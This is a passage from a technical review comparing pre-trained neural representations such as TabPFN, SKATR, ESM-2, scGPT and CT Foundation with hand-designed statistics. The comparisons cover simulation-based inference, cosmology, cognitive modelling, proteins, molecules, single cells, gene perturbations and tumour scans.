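They draw a value of θ₁ from TabPFN's prediction, add θ₁ to the table as an extra column, predict θ₂, and repeat for the remaining parameters. When there are more than 10,000 simulations, they keep the 10,000 whose data are most similar to the observed data. In principle this does not bias the posterior, because selecting simulations by their data leaves the distribution of parameters for any given data unchanged.

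With 100 simulations, the method was much more accurate on most benchmark tasks than neural estimators trained from scratch. Vetter and colleagues also applied it to a model of the pyloric network, a circuit of neurons in crabs, which has 31 unknown parameters. They needed about 50,000 simulations, compared with 150,000 for a recent alternative. An earlier analysis had used 18 million, but it produced a neural network that works for any recording, not just one.

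TabPFN received 15 established statistics of the voltage recordings, not the recordings themselves. In a second application, to single neurons, it received seven. People still designed the summary, and TabPFN replaced only the step from the summary to the posterior, so the experiments did not test TabPFN against a hand-designed statistic. On a benchmark with too many columns for TabPFN, a network that learned the summary and the posterior together did better than TabPFN with a separately trained summary.

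### TabPFN as a frozen encoder

Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, use TabPFN to produce the summary instead. Their method, PFN-NPE, has four steps:

1. Pick 1,000 simulations at random as the context.
2. For each parameter d, make a table with that parameter as the target, and add the dataset x that needs a summary as a row without a target. Record the numbers h_d(x) that TabPFN's last layer computes for this row.
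3. Join these lists and compress them to 64 numbers with principal component analysis: s(x) = PCA[h₁(x), …, h_D(x)].
4. Train a *normalizing flow*, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into the posterior, on the summaries of all the simulations.

The researchers tested this on 17 tasks with 10,000 training simulations each. They scored each posterior by training a classifier to distinguish its samples from those of a reference posterior. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. They compared PFN-NPE with using TabPFN directly, and with using the same kind of flow on a 64-number summary that a small network learned for each task. The table shows the scores for six of the tasks, where lower is better.

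| Task | Frozen TabPFN summary | Summary learned for the task | Direct use of TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (a posterior with two crescents) | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.602 |
| Two moons with irrelevant columns | 0.582 | 0.917 | 0.603 |
| Spread of an epidemic | 0.608 | 0.647 | 0.544 |
| Predators and prey | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.832 |
| Time series, each value depending on the last | 0.783 | 0.692 | 0.728 |
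| Time series returning to a long-run mean | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.890 |

Direct use had the best score on 11 of the 17 tasks, the frozen summary on four and the learned summary on two. A few of these wins were by 0.001 or less, which is smaller than the variation between random seeds. The frozen summary beat the learned one on 10 of the 15 tasks where the researchers ran both.

The frozen summary had its largest advantage when the data contained irrelevant columns. Adding them to the two-moons task worsened the learned summary's score from 0.561 to 0.917 but hardly affected either use of TabPFN. With 100,000 simulations, the learned summary's score improved to 0.602. Pre-training had evidently biased TabPFN towards ignoring columns that do not help predict the target, while a network trained from scratch needed many more simulations to learn this.

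Direct use may have won more often partly because it could use all 10,000 simulations as context, ten times as many as the frozen encoder. But it is slow when there are many observed datasets. In three timing tests, drawing samples for ten datasets took 253 to 396 seconds. The frozen summary took 27 to 73 seconds to set up, after which drawing samples took almost no time.

### Single parameters and joint structure

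PFN-NPE applies TabPFN to each parameter separately, which can lose information about how the parameters depend on each other. Suppose two parameters can each be −1 or +1, and one dataset implies they are equal while another implies they are opposite. In both cases, each parameter on its own is equally likely to be −1 or +1. A summary that records only the separate posteriors is therefore identical for the two datasets, and the best posterior based on it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Using TabPFN directly avoids this problem because it predicts the second parameter from both the data and the first parameter.

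TabPFN's frozen summaries may contain more than the separate single-parameter posteriors, so Pickens and colleagues checked the results. Linear readouts of the summaries recovered the location and spread of these posteriors well on many tasks. The classifier's average score was also always lower for one parameter at a time than for all parameters together, by 0.025 to 0.226 depending on the task. On SLCP, a benchmark whose posterior has a complicated shape, the scores were 0.620 and 0.826.

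Some gap is to be expected even if no joint structure is lost, because a classifier that receives all the parameters can combine several small errors. To rule this out, the researchers replaced each parameter's values with their ranks in the two sets of samples combined, and the scores stayed close to the joint ones. But this test cannot distinguish lost joint structure from combined small errors. Ranking the two sets together preserves any difference between their single-parameter distributions, so the score should hardly change in either case. Ranking each set separately would have removed those differences.

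The loss could also arise after the encoder. Using a larger flow or keeping all of TabPFN's numbers instead of 64 made almost no difference on most tasks. More simulations helped on some tasks. With 100,000, the SLCP score fell from 0.826 to 0.732, so part of the earlier error came from training the flow on too few examples.

On the time series in which each value depends on the last, however, the frozen summary's score stayed at 0.783, while the learned summary's fell from 0.692 to 0.581. The frozen summary had probably lost information that was in the data. The simulator computes each value as

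xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation σ, and the task is to infer ρ and log σ from 50 values. Multiplying out the likelihood shows that it depends on the data only through A − 2ρB + ρ²C, where

A = Σₜ₌₁⁵⁰ xₜ², B = Σₜ₌₂⁵⁰ xₜxₜ₋₁ and C = Σₜ₌₂⁴⁹ xₜ².

These three sums are therefore sufficient, and someone who knows the model can write them down without training a network. TabPFN has to infer from the context which pairs of columns to multiply, because its synthetic tables give no special meaning to neighbouring columns.

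Pickens and colleagues did not include a hand-designed summary as a baseline, but they suggest adding such statistics to the TabPFN summaries in future work. Their closest comparison is between two tasks that use the same model, one providing the data as ten sufficient statistics and the other as 100 raw yes-or-no outcomes. The frozen summary scored 0.657 with the statistics and 0.707 with the raw data. When TabPFN was used directly, the scores were 0.559 and 0.593. Lower scores are better, so a well-chosen statistic made the task easier even with a pre-trained network.

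### Estimating many rates from counts

For a simpler problem, there are proofs that a pre-trained network can match classical estimators. Suppose an insurer knows how many accidents each of many drivers had last year and wants to estimate each driver's underlying rate θ. The counts follow Poisson distributions, and the rates come from an unknown distribution G. Let f(x) be the probability that a random driver has x accidents. Since

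θ · e^(−θ) θˣ/x! = (x + 1) · e^(−θ) θˣ⁺¹/(x + 1)!,

averaging over G gives the posterior mean

E[θ | x] = (x + 1) f(x + 1)/f(x).

The formula depends on G only through f, which the insurer can estimate from the data. An estimator by the statistician Herbert Robbins replaces f(x) with the number of drivers who had x accidents. If 700 drivers had no accidents and 200 had one, the estimate for a driver with none is 1 × 200/700, or about 0.29. Such methods are called *empirical Bayes* because they learn the prior from the data. *Empirical Bayes in Action, and How Pretraining/Transformer Solves It* (Han, 2026) says that the Good–Turing formula for word frequencies has the same form, and that it works much better than adding one to every count but needs adjustment for common words.

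Robbins's estimator depends on a hand-designed summary, the number of drivers with each count. *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can approximate this estimator, or one that first estimates G by maximum likelihood, as closely as desired.

*Universal priors* (2026) considers pre-training such a network to estimate the rates in synthetic datasets, each with its own randomly drawn G. It proves that some simple ways of drawing G are *universal*, meaning that for any true G, the ideal estimator's error approaches that of someone who knows G as the number of counts grows. A trained transformer has the same property if it comes close enough to this ideal estimator.

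Neither theorem guarantees that training will find the right weights. Both theorems also assume that the later data follow the same Poisson model as the synthetic data and that only G is new. TabPFN has no comparable guarantee for an arbitrary simulator, so researchers have to test it on each new kind of problem.

### From cheap simulations to expensive ones

*SKATR* (Ore, Heneka and Plehn, 2024) pre-trained an encoder for maps of hydrogen in the early universe. Neutral hydrogen emits radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Astronomers will observe these waves with the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, to study the period when the first stars and galaxies formed. Realistic simulations of these maps take a lot of computing time, but rough ones take little.

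SKATR is a vision transformer that learns from light cones without being given the parameters that produced them. In each training step, the researchers hide some patches of a light cone x, leaving a partial version x̃. An encoder f processes the visible patches, while a second encoder g processes the complete light cone. A small network h then predicts g's output for each hidden patch i. Training changes f and h to reduce the average of

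|g(x)ᵢ − h(f(x̃))ᵢ|

over the hidden patches. Afterwards, the researchers discard g and h, apply f to complete light cones and average its output over all patches. This turns each light cone into 360 numbers.

Ore and colleagues pre-trained SKATR on coarse simulations, in which the mass of the dark matter particles had no visible effect. A small network given the frozen encoder's summaries of finer simulations still learned to estimate this mass about as well as a transformer trained directly on those simulations. This matters for reuse because the encoder kept information that nothing in pre-training had linked to any parameter.

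Pietschke, Heneka and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-simulator transfer with foundation-model summaries*, extended the idea to a different simulator. They pre-trained SKATR on 67,325 light cones from 21cmFAST, which takes about 15 minutes of processor time per light cone. They then froze it and applied it to light cones from Loreli II, which follows radiation through gas in detail and takes 300 to 500 processor hours per light cone. The two simulators also have different parameters. Finally, they trained an inference network to turn the 360 numbers SKATR produces into a posterior for five Loreli II parameters.

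They compared SKATR with two encoders of the same design. One had learned to predict the 21cmFAST parameters from the same light cones, which take little compute to simulate. The other had trained only on the labelled Loreli II light cones, so the researchers trained it from scratch for each amount of data. The table gives the average R² over the five parameters on 1,150 test light cones. For the noisy columns, the researchers added realistic telescope noise to the Loreli II data and removed the scales that foreground radiation would contaminate.

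| Encoder | Clean, 500 labelled | Clean, 6,517 labelled | Noisy, 500 labelled | Noisy, 6,517 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKATR | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Trained to predict 21cmFAST parameters | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Trained on Loreli II | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

With 2,500 labelled light cones, SKATR reached 0.97, slightly more than the encoder trained on all 6,517. It needed about 4,000 fewer labelled light cones, which corresponds to 1.6 million processor hours. The simulations for pre-training took about 17,000 processor hours, and the pre-training itself took 110 hours on a graphics processor.

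The encoder pre-trained to predict the 21cmFAST parameters lost much more accuracy under noise than SKATR, although neither was pre-trained on noisy data. Similarly, Ore and colleagues had found that an encoder pre-trained with labels usually gave worse results than a transformer trained from scratch on the new data. This is probably because a network trained to predict a few parameters can discard all other information, or rely on details peculiar to one simulator. Pietschke and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and have not yet analysed what the 360 numbers represent.

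The gap between 0.90 and 0.59 probably exaggerates the value of pre-training. The encoder trained on 500 clean light cones did worse than the one trained on 500 noisy ones, although noise can only remove information. This suggests that the encoder trained on clean data was overfitting. Ore and colleagues had already found that a transformer of SKATR's size overfits when trained from scratch, so they used a smaller one as their baseline. Pietschke and colleagues instead gave every encoder the same size to isolate the effect of pre-training. When they added rotated and reflected copies of the light cones, the encoder trained on Loreli II roughly matched SKATR with all 6,517 labels. SKATR kept its advantage when labels were scarce, so that part of the result seems sound.

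Neither study compared SKATR with a hand-designed statistic. The original paper used a convolutional network and vision transformers as baselines. It mentions the power spectrum only in the introduction, as a method that misses non-Gaussian information. The second study tested only the three neural encoders. SKATR can replace many computationally intensive simulations for training a network, but neither study tested whether it can replace the power spectrum or wavelet scattering.

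An untrained encoder would also have been a useful control. In the second study, g kept its random starting weights, so SKATR learned to predict the outputs of a random network. Averaging g's outputs gives a 360-number summary that needs no pre-training. Random filters worked well for textures and simple time series, so some of SKATR's accuracy may come from the architecture and the averaging.

### An encoder for models of decision-making

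Psychologists often model a decision as the accumulation of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, which determines both the choice and the response time. They may test many versions of such a model, and each normally needs its own inference network. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single network, CogFormerV2, to cover more than 14.6 billion versions from three families of models. Training used 192 million simulated datasets and took about a day on one graphics processor.

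The encoder applies attention across the trials of an experiment to produce a summary that does not depend on their order. On the familiar families, CogFormerV2 was slightly less accurate than networks trained for a single version. For the best-known family, the diffusion decision model, its median normalised error was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for the single-version network.

The researchers then froze the encoder and reused it for a model from outside the three families, in which evidence builds up differently depending on which option a person is looking at. They trained only a new inference network on the encoder's 128-number summaries. As a baseline, they trained a new encoder that produced 16-number summaries, along with its own inference network. Both approaches used 3.2 million simulated datasets and recovered most parameters about equally well.

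Neither approach reliably recovered the attentional discount, which describes how much less weight people give to the option they are not looking at. Huang and colleagues conclude that the simulated experiment contains too little information about this parameter. The purpose-trained encoder's failure supports that conclusion, but both networks might have missed the same information. Without the purpose-trained encoder, nobody could have told whether the frozen summary had lost the information or the experiment had never contained enough of it. The researchers describe finding a general method for telling these cases apart as an open problem.

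The two encoders organised the datasets in noticeably different ways but led to similar estimates. This is possible because a summary can be rescaled or rearranged without losing information. An encoder's usefulness for a new task therefore does not depend on reproducing the features of one trained for that task.

The comparison also used 3.2 million datasets, which is plenty for training a new encoder, so it did not test learning from little data. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned all of CogFormerV2 on 12.8 million more datasets from another unfamiliar family. Its median error was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for networks trained on single versions from that family, so pre-training did not make up for the lack of specialised training.

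Huang and colleagues did not compare the frozen encoder with a hand-designed statistic. An obvious candidate in psychology is the quantiles of response times for each choice. The researchers used these to check how well fitted models reproduced real experiments, but not as an alternative input to the inference network. They warn that their encoder may have discarded details that no model in pre-training depended on, such as the extreme tails of the response times.

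### Pre-training on the standard cosmological model

The risk is greatest when a new task changes the meaning of a familiar feature. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, using extensions of ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. Simulating these extensions often takes much more computation than simulating ΛCDM, so it would help to learn most of the task from ΛCDM simulations.

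One study trained fully connected networks on up to 22,000 ΛCDM simulations to estimate five parameters, including Ωm and σ₈. It then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of simulations with massive neutrinos, modified gravity, or one of two kinds of non-Gaussian initial conditions. In most experiments, the input was the power spectrum, given as 79 numbers. For neutrinos, the study also tried the *marked* power spectrum, which weights each point by the density around it and is much more sensitive to neutrino mass. Every network therefore took a hand-designed statistic as input, and the study compared pre-training with random starting weights, not with the statistic.

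Pre-training usually helped. For massive neutrinos and the ordinary power spectrum, it cut the number of fine-tuning simulations needed for a given total error almost tenfold. It also reduced total error for modified gravity and for one kind of non-Gaussian initial conditions. For the other kind, pre-training made almost no difference, because those simulations kept all the ΛCDM parameters fixed, which left the network little to reuse.

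With the marked power spectrum, however, pre-training caused negative transfer when there were few fine-tuning simulations: the estimates of σ₈ and neutrino mass got worse, although the total error over all parameters still fell. Massive neutrinos reduce clumping on small scales, which looks much like a lower σ₈. In ΛCDM simulations with massless neutrinos, a network can safely use small-scale clumping to estimate σ₈, but it has to unlearn this when neutrino mass also varies.

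A simplified example shows why such a starting point can be worse than none. Let s be the strength of clumping and m the reduction due to neutrinos. Suppose large scales give a rough measurement L = s + noise, with a standard deviation of 1, and small scales give a precise one, S = s − m + noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If m is always zero, the best way to combine them is

0.01 L + 0.99 S.

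If m could be anything, S alone gives no information about s, and the best estimate is L. The correct weights are then (1, 0). The pre-trained weights of (0.01, 0.99) are 1.4 away from these, while weights of (0, 0) are only 1 away. With few examples, training may not move the pre-trained weights far enough.

Krishnaraj and colleagues found signs of such a change in their networks. They measured how much each part of the marked power spectrum contributed to the estimates before and after fine-tuning on 50 neutrino simulations. Before fine-tuning, the estimate of σ₈ relied heavily on small scales. Afterwards it relied more on large scales, and the effect of the small scales had reversed sign. The ordinary power spectrum did not cause the same problem, probably because it contains little information about neutrino mass.

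They also tested two other ways of reusing the network. Their main method gave it spare outputs during pre-training, which did not affect the loss and were later used for the new parameters. Adding new outputs only at fine-tuning gave worse results when there were many simulations. Freezing the network and using ten of its internal numbers as a summary was worst overall, and could increase even the total error. This method was comparable to the others with fewer than about 100 simulations, but more simulations could not correct what the frozen network had learned.

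In the simplified example, freezing the network would be like keeping only the number 0.01 L + 0.99 S. This number is an excellent summary for estimating s when m is zero. But when m is unknown, a low value could mean either weak clumping or heavy neutrinos, and we no longer have the measurement L that could separate them.

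## Pre-trained representations against hand-designed features in biology, chemistry and medicine

The tests of SKATR and CogFormerV2 left out hand-designed statistics. Biologists, chemists and medical researchers have compared pre-trained representations with hand-designed features many times, because their fields still rely on features developed over decades.

### Proteins: positions that change together

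A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often survives only alongside a matching mutation at the other. Biologists therefore look for clues to the shape by collecting related sequences, lining them up so that corresponding positions share a column (a *multiple sequence alignment*), and looking for columns that change together.

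Plain correlation is misleading here because it spreads along chains of contacts. Suppose position 1 touches position 2, position 2 touches position 3, and each of these pairs has a correlation of 0.5. If 3 depends on 1 only through 2, they have a correlation of 0.25 without touching. Inverting the table of correlations removes this indirect effect, and the entry for 1 and 3 becomes exactly zero. For a real alignment, a standard method computes

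W = −(C + sI)⁻¹,

where C is the covariance between every amino acid at every position and every other, and the constant s limits the effect of noise. Each pair of positions gets 20 × 20 numbers in W, and the overall size of these numbers indicates how likely the two positions are to touch. As *Foundation models in molecular biology* recounts, methods based on such statistics came to dominate structure prediction.

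AlphaFold 2 takes an alignment of related sequences as input. ESMFold and OmegaFold take a single sequence and use a *protein language model*, a transformer pre-trained to fill in hidden amino acids in unaligned sequences. ESMFold is much faster than AlphaFold 2 because it skips the search for related sequences, but it is less accurate on average.

Single-sequence models may still depend on the same statistics. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, looked for them in ESM-2, the language model inside ESMFold. They replaced each amino acid in a protein with each of the 20 kinds and recorded how the network's predictions changed at every position. This gives a table of the same shape as W, and applying the same procedure to the linear model gives W itself. They then predicted contacts from both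 tables for 1,431 proteins. Each score below is the share of correct predictions among the L/2 most confident ones for pairs more than 24 positions apart, where L is the protein's length.

| Method | Needs an alignment | Trained on known structures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse covariance (W) | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| Frozen ESM-2, replacement table | No | No | 0.80 |
| ESM-2 with a trained contact layer | No | Yes | 0.87 |

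The frozen network beat the simplest form of the hand-designed statistic, but AlphaFold 2 extracts much more information from an alignment than that statistic does. All the proteins tested had more than 1,000 known relatives. ESM-2 is less accurate for proteins with few relatives in its training data, so the result doesn't show that it can help where alignments are poor.

A full table of couplings for each of the roughly 20,000 known protein families would take about 261 billion numbers. Keeping only the couplings between amino acids that touch would take about 4 billion, close to the 3 billion weights at which ESM-2 stops improving much. Zhang and colleagues think the network compresses the statistics further by storing pairs of short motifs that many families share. To test this, they hid a whole protein except for two touching stretches of 11 amino acids, then revealed more of the sequence.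 For stretches close together in the sequence, the network recovered half of the contact predictions once about 16 amino acids on the outer side of each stretch were visible. Revealing these neighbours worked about three times as well as revealing the same number of amino acids at random. In one starch-binding protein, the prediction went from absent to complete when the number of visible neighbours on each side rose from 13 to 14.

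The researchers also found evidence against ESM-2 having learned the physics of folding. They took 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded region and so probably cannot fold normally. ESMFold, OmegaFold and AlphaFold 2 generally predicted the shape of the full protein with a piece missing, leaving water-repelling surfaces exposed. Nobody has measured the true structures of these variants, so the predictions are probably wrong, but this is not certain. The shared apparent error suggests that AlphaFold 2 and the language-model methods both rely on evolutionary statistics.

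Pre-training has therefore replaced building an alignment for each new protein, but the network still uses much the same statistic. One would expect this from the theory of predictive sufficiency, because a network cannot predict a hidden amino acid well without information about the positions that constrain it. However, *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that these models capture which amino acids are likely in a given context, but not how a set of sequences descended from one another.

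### Molecules: counting small pieces

Chemists often describe a molecule by counting its small pieces. The best-known method, the *extended-connectivity fingerprint* (ECFP), starts at each atom and records the atom itself, then everything within one bond of it, then within two bonds, up to a chosen distance. It stores the count of each piece in a list of fixed length, for example 2,048 entries. To assign a piece its place in the list, the method converts the piece into a large number, divides by the length of the list and uses the remainder. Two different pieces occasionally share a place.

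ECFP applies the same local operation to every atom and adds up the results, so it resembles a convolutional layer with fixed filters followed by a sum. A *graph neural network* has a similar structure, but training determines how each atom combines information from its neighbours.

Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025), in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, compared 24 pre-trained networks with four hand-designed fingerprints. They used 25 classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic, and tested on molecules whose core structures differed from those in the training set. They froze the networks and trained the same three simple classifiers on either the networks' outputs or the fingerprints. The table lists some of the 28 methods, with their average rank among all 28 and their average AUC.

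| Method | What pre-training predicts | Average rank | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheMeleon | Mordred descriptors | 5.24 | 81.17% |
| R-MAT | Hidden parts, then 200 chemical properties | 6.52 | 80.91% |
| MolBERT | Hidden text and 200 chemical descriptors | 8.16 | 80.51% |
| ChemBERTa | 200 chemical descriptors | 8.68 | 80.01% |
| ECFP | (hand-designed) | 8.80 | 79.95% |
| Mordred | (hand-designed) | 8.92 | 80.22% |
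| MoLFormer | Hidden text | 11.30 | 79.80% |
| ChemFM | Next symbol | 14.96 | 78.34% |
| ContextPred | Surrounding structure | 24.24 | 72.09% |

("Text" here means a molecule's formula written as a line of symbols. Mordred is a long list of properties that chemists defined, some physical and some describing the pattern of bonds.)

Only CheMeleon was better than ECFP by the main statistical test. It did better on 12 datasets, did worse on two and came within one percentage point on the other 11. A stricter version of the test was inconclusive even for this comparison. On 11 further datasets, CheMeleon averaged 82.13% and ECFP 80.98%, but results varied widely within datasets. Praski and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 0.7 points on a new dataset, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the two methods are equivalent in practice. ECFP also takes less than a second to process 10,000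 molecules on ordinary processors, while CheMeleon takes ten seconds on a graphics processor and R-MAT about four minutes.

The four networks ranked above ECFP had all learned to predict properties that chemists had already defined, so hand-designed features were the target of pre-training instead of the input to the classifier. CheMeleon did more than copy the Mordred descriptors it was trained to predict, because it scored higher than they did. The ranking alone cannot show that this training target explains the four networks' higher scores, because the networks also have different architectures. But the version of ChemBERTa trained to predict chemical descriptors beat the version trained to predict hidden text at every model size and with every classifier.

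The benchmark leaves out fine-tuning, partly because many chemical datasets are so small that a fine-tuned network would overfit. It therefore provides little evidence about tasks with tens of thousands of labelled molecules, where fine-tuning could adapt a network's features. Praski and colleagues also chose the best version of each network by its performance on the test datasets. This slightly favours networks with many versions, so it does not explain ECFP's strong results.

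### Single cells: keeping the most variable genes

A single-cell dataset is a table with one row per cell and one column for each of about 20,000 genes. Each entry measures one gene's activity in one cell. Many genes vary little between cells, or vary mostly because of measurement noise. Biologists commonly keep only the *highly variable genes*, often the top 2,000, assuming that differences between cell types appear as variation in gene activity.

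scGPT and Geneformer are transformers pre-trained on about 33 million and 27 million human cells. Both learn by filling in hidden genes. scGPT receives each gene's activity sorted into 50 levels, while Geneformer receives a list of genes in order of activity. Their developers mostly fine-tuned them for each task, but biologists often explore data without labels, which rules fine-tuning out.

In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) therefore tested both networks frozen. They measured how well each network's output separated known cell types on five datasets. Overall, the 2,000 most variable genes did better than both networks on every measure, although scGPT beat them on one dataset of 12,000 blood cells. Harmony and scVI, two established methods that researchers fit to each dataset separately, also usually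 did better than the networks. scGPT's pre-training data included two of the five datasets, so the comparison should have favoured it.

The networks also did poorly at removing *batch effects*, differences caused by the laboratory or instrument rather than the cells. On pancreas data from five sources, Geneformer's output grouped cells mainly by source. In every dataset, batch explained more of the variation in Geneformer's output than in the original measurements. The highly variable genes scored best on mixing batches, although Harmony and scVI looked better in two-dimensional plots.

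To find the cause, Kedzierska and colleagues checked how well the networks performed their pre-training tasks. When scGPT had to fill in a gene from the other genes alone, it predicted roughly the average level whatever the true value, and its error was higher than if it had always guessed the average. Geneformer's predicted order of genes had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true order. Pre-training did help scGPT, which separated cell types better than a copy with random weights in the median over datasets. But the version trained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than the one trained on 10 million blood and bone marrow cells, even on tissues other than blood and bone marrow.

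In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's developer says that it improved accuracy on a range of tasks, with and without fine-tuning. One example is the discovery of a previously unknown regulator gene in heart muscle cells, which laboratory experiments confirmed. This is a more demanding use than sorting cells into types, and it shows that a model can do poorly on the benchmark and still suggest a good experiment. But one success does not show how often the model's suggestions are right, or whether a simpler method would have suggested the same gene.

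Results are similar in newer benchmarks of frozen networks. In *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, published in January 2026, selecting highly variable genes and then applying principal component analysis remained competitive with the pre-trained networks and often beat them. The networks did better when there were very few labels, and many gave better classifications than raw gene activity with a single labelled cell of each type. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, from March 2026, compared eleven networks on 29 datasets and still ranked scGPT and Geneformer among the top three, although its ranking counts ease of use as well as performance.

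### Gene perturbations: sums and averages

A harder task is to predict what happens to every other gene when an experimenter switches one gene up or down. Such a *perturbation* experiment is expensive, so a network that could predict its result would be valuable. Here the competing features are very simple. For a perturbation of two genes A and B at once, the additive baseline predicts

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control),

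where each y lists the activity of all genes on a logarithmic scale. If some gene has a level of 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 after perturbing A and 5.5 after perturbing B, the prediction for both together is 6.5. A measured value of 6.1 would mean that the two perturbations partly cancel, which geneticists call a buffering interaction.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared this additive formula with five pre-trained networks and two other deep learning models, using measurements of 100 single and 124 double perturbations in a line of leukaemia cells. They fine-tuned or trained the models on all the single perturbations and half of the double ones, except for one network meant to be used frozen. On the other half, every model had a substantially higher error than the additive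 formula, which uses no data from double perturbations. The models were also no better at finding interactions than a baseline that predicts no change from untreated cells.

For genes that nobody has perturbed in the training data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where Y holds the measured activity of each gene after each perturbation. G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, W is a 10 × 10 table of weights, and b is each gene's average over the training perturbations. On three datasets, none of the deep learning models consistently beat this linear model, or even b alone.

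The formula also lets researchers test pre-trained representations without the rest of the network. When they took G from scGPT or scFoundation, another network pre-trained on cells, the linear model beat the average but did not consistently beat the version that had learned G from the training data. When they took P from perturbation experiments on a different cell line, the linear model consistently beat every other method. This is also pre-training, in a very simple form, and it uses the right kind of data, measurements of perturbed cells.

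The researchers asked the models' developers to review their code. The developers of one model, CPA, submitted a correction, but it made the results worse, so the published comparison uses the original. In October 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* raised a broader objection, attributing the negative results largely to the choice of metrics. Metrics matter because many genes respond in the same way to almost any perturbation, and an average captures that shared response without distinguishing between perturbations. But in tests on ten datasets with *Systema*, a framework designed to measure effects beyond the shared response, simple averages also performed comparably to existing models. An April 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, takes the view that "the jury is still out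 on this matter".

The strongest evidence for pre-trained representations comes from the company GenBio AI, where Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models for *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. On the leukaemia data used for the double perturbations, they too found little benefit. But on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, the representations differed clearly. They kept most of the networks frozen and predicted the effect of perturbing a new gene from the measured effects of the genes with the most similar representations.

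The ten best representations all came from existing biological knowledge. They included networks of known protein interactions, databases of gene functions, and a language model's encoding of written descriptions of genes. In one cell line, the best representation closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. scGPT and GenBio AI's own cell model clearly beat a baseline computed from untreated cells but ranked below the best knowledge-based representations, even though GenBio AI has an interest in showing that such models work.

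These results agree with those of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues more than the titles of the two papers suggest. Both papers found that pre-training on unperturbed cells helped only modestly, and that simple methods were sufficient once the representation was good. Cole and colleagues report that elaborate generative models did no better than averaging similar genes. Fine-tuning was unreliable. One way of fine-tuning GenBio AI's cell model lowered its error, another raised it, and fine-tuning a protein-interaction network made it significantly worse than leaving it frozen. In a separate test, where other cell lines had already undergone the same perturbations, replacing the representations with arbitrary labels made little difference on most measures, so knowledge about a gene matters most when nobody has yet perturbed it.

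In the 2025 round of an annual competition run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, teams predicted the effects of perturbations in embryonic stem cells. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all the models had a larger average error than a simple baseline, though many did better on other measures, such as telling perturbations apart. The winning team combined a pre-trained network with plain statistics, including how often each gene had responded to perturbations in the training data. The team reported that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines.

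The next competition was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had only measurements of untreated cells, though they could train on any other data (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). The sequencing company Illumina (2026) won and credits the result to its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large dataset of cell measurements. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the winning score as 0.4399 and reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments. This fits the earlier finding that perturbation data from other cells are the most useful starting point.

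### CT scans: measuring an outlined tumour

*Radiomics* turns a medical scan into a list of numbers. A doctor or a program first outlines the tumour. Software then measures the tumour's shape, the distribution of brightness inside it, and its texture, for example by counting how often two particular grey levels occur side by side. It repeats many of these measurements after applying filters such as wavelets, which Portilla and Simoncelli's hand-designed texture statistics also use. Outlining tumours takes experts a lot of time, and two experts may draw different outlines.

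Schmitz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches*, tested whether a pre-trained network can do without the outline. They used scans of 2,327 patients with head and neck cancer to predict whether the cancer would spread to distant parts of the body within two years. Google had pre-trained the network, CT Foundation, on more than 500,000 CT scans paired with radiologists' reports. They kept it frozen and used the 1,408 numbers it produces for each scan. Radiomics gave 1,316 numbers. They gave both sets of numbers, along with 14 clinical facts such as age and tumour stage, to a small neural network and to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The table gives the AUC on 508 held-out patients.

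| Input | Small neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| CT Foundation and clinical facts | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Radiomics and clinical facts | 0.772 | 0.792 |
| Transformer trained from scratch on the tumour region, and clinical facts | 0.753 | |
| Radiomics, the same transformer and clinical facts | 0.794 | |
| Clinical facts only | | 0.771 |
| CT Foundation only | 0.707 | |
| Radiomics only | 0.718 | |

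The pre-trained network scored higher than radiomics with one classifier and about the same with the other. Without the clinical facts, radiomics scored slightly higher. None of the tested differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 84 of the test patients had a cancer that spread, and the 95% confidence interval for CT Foundation ran from 0.736 to 0.846, so the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

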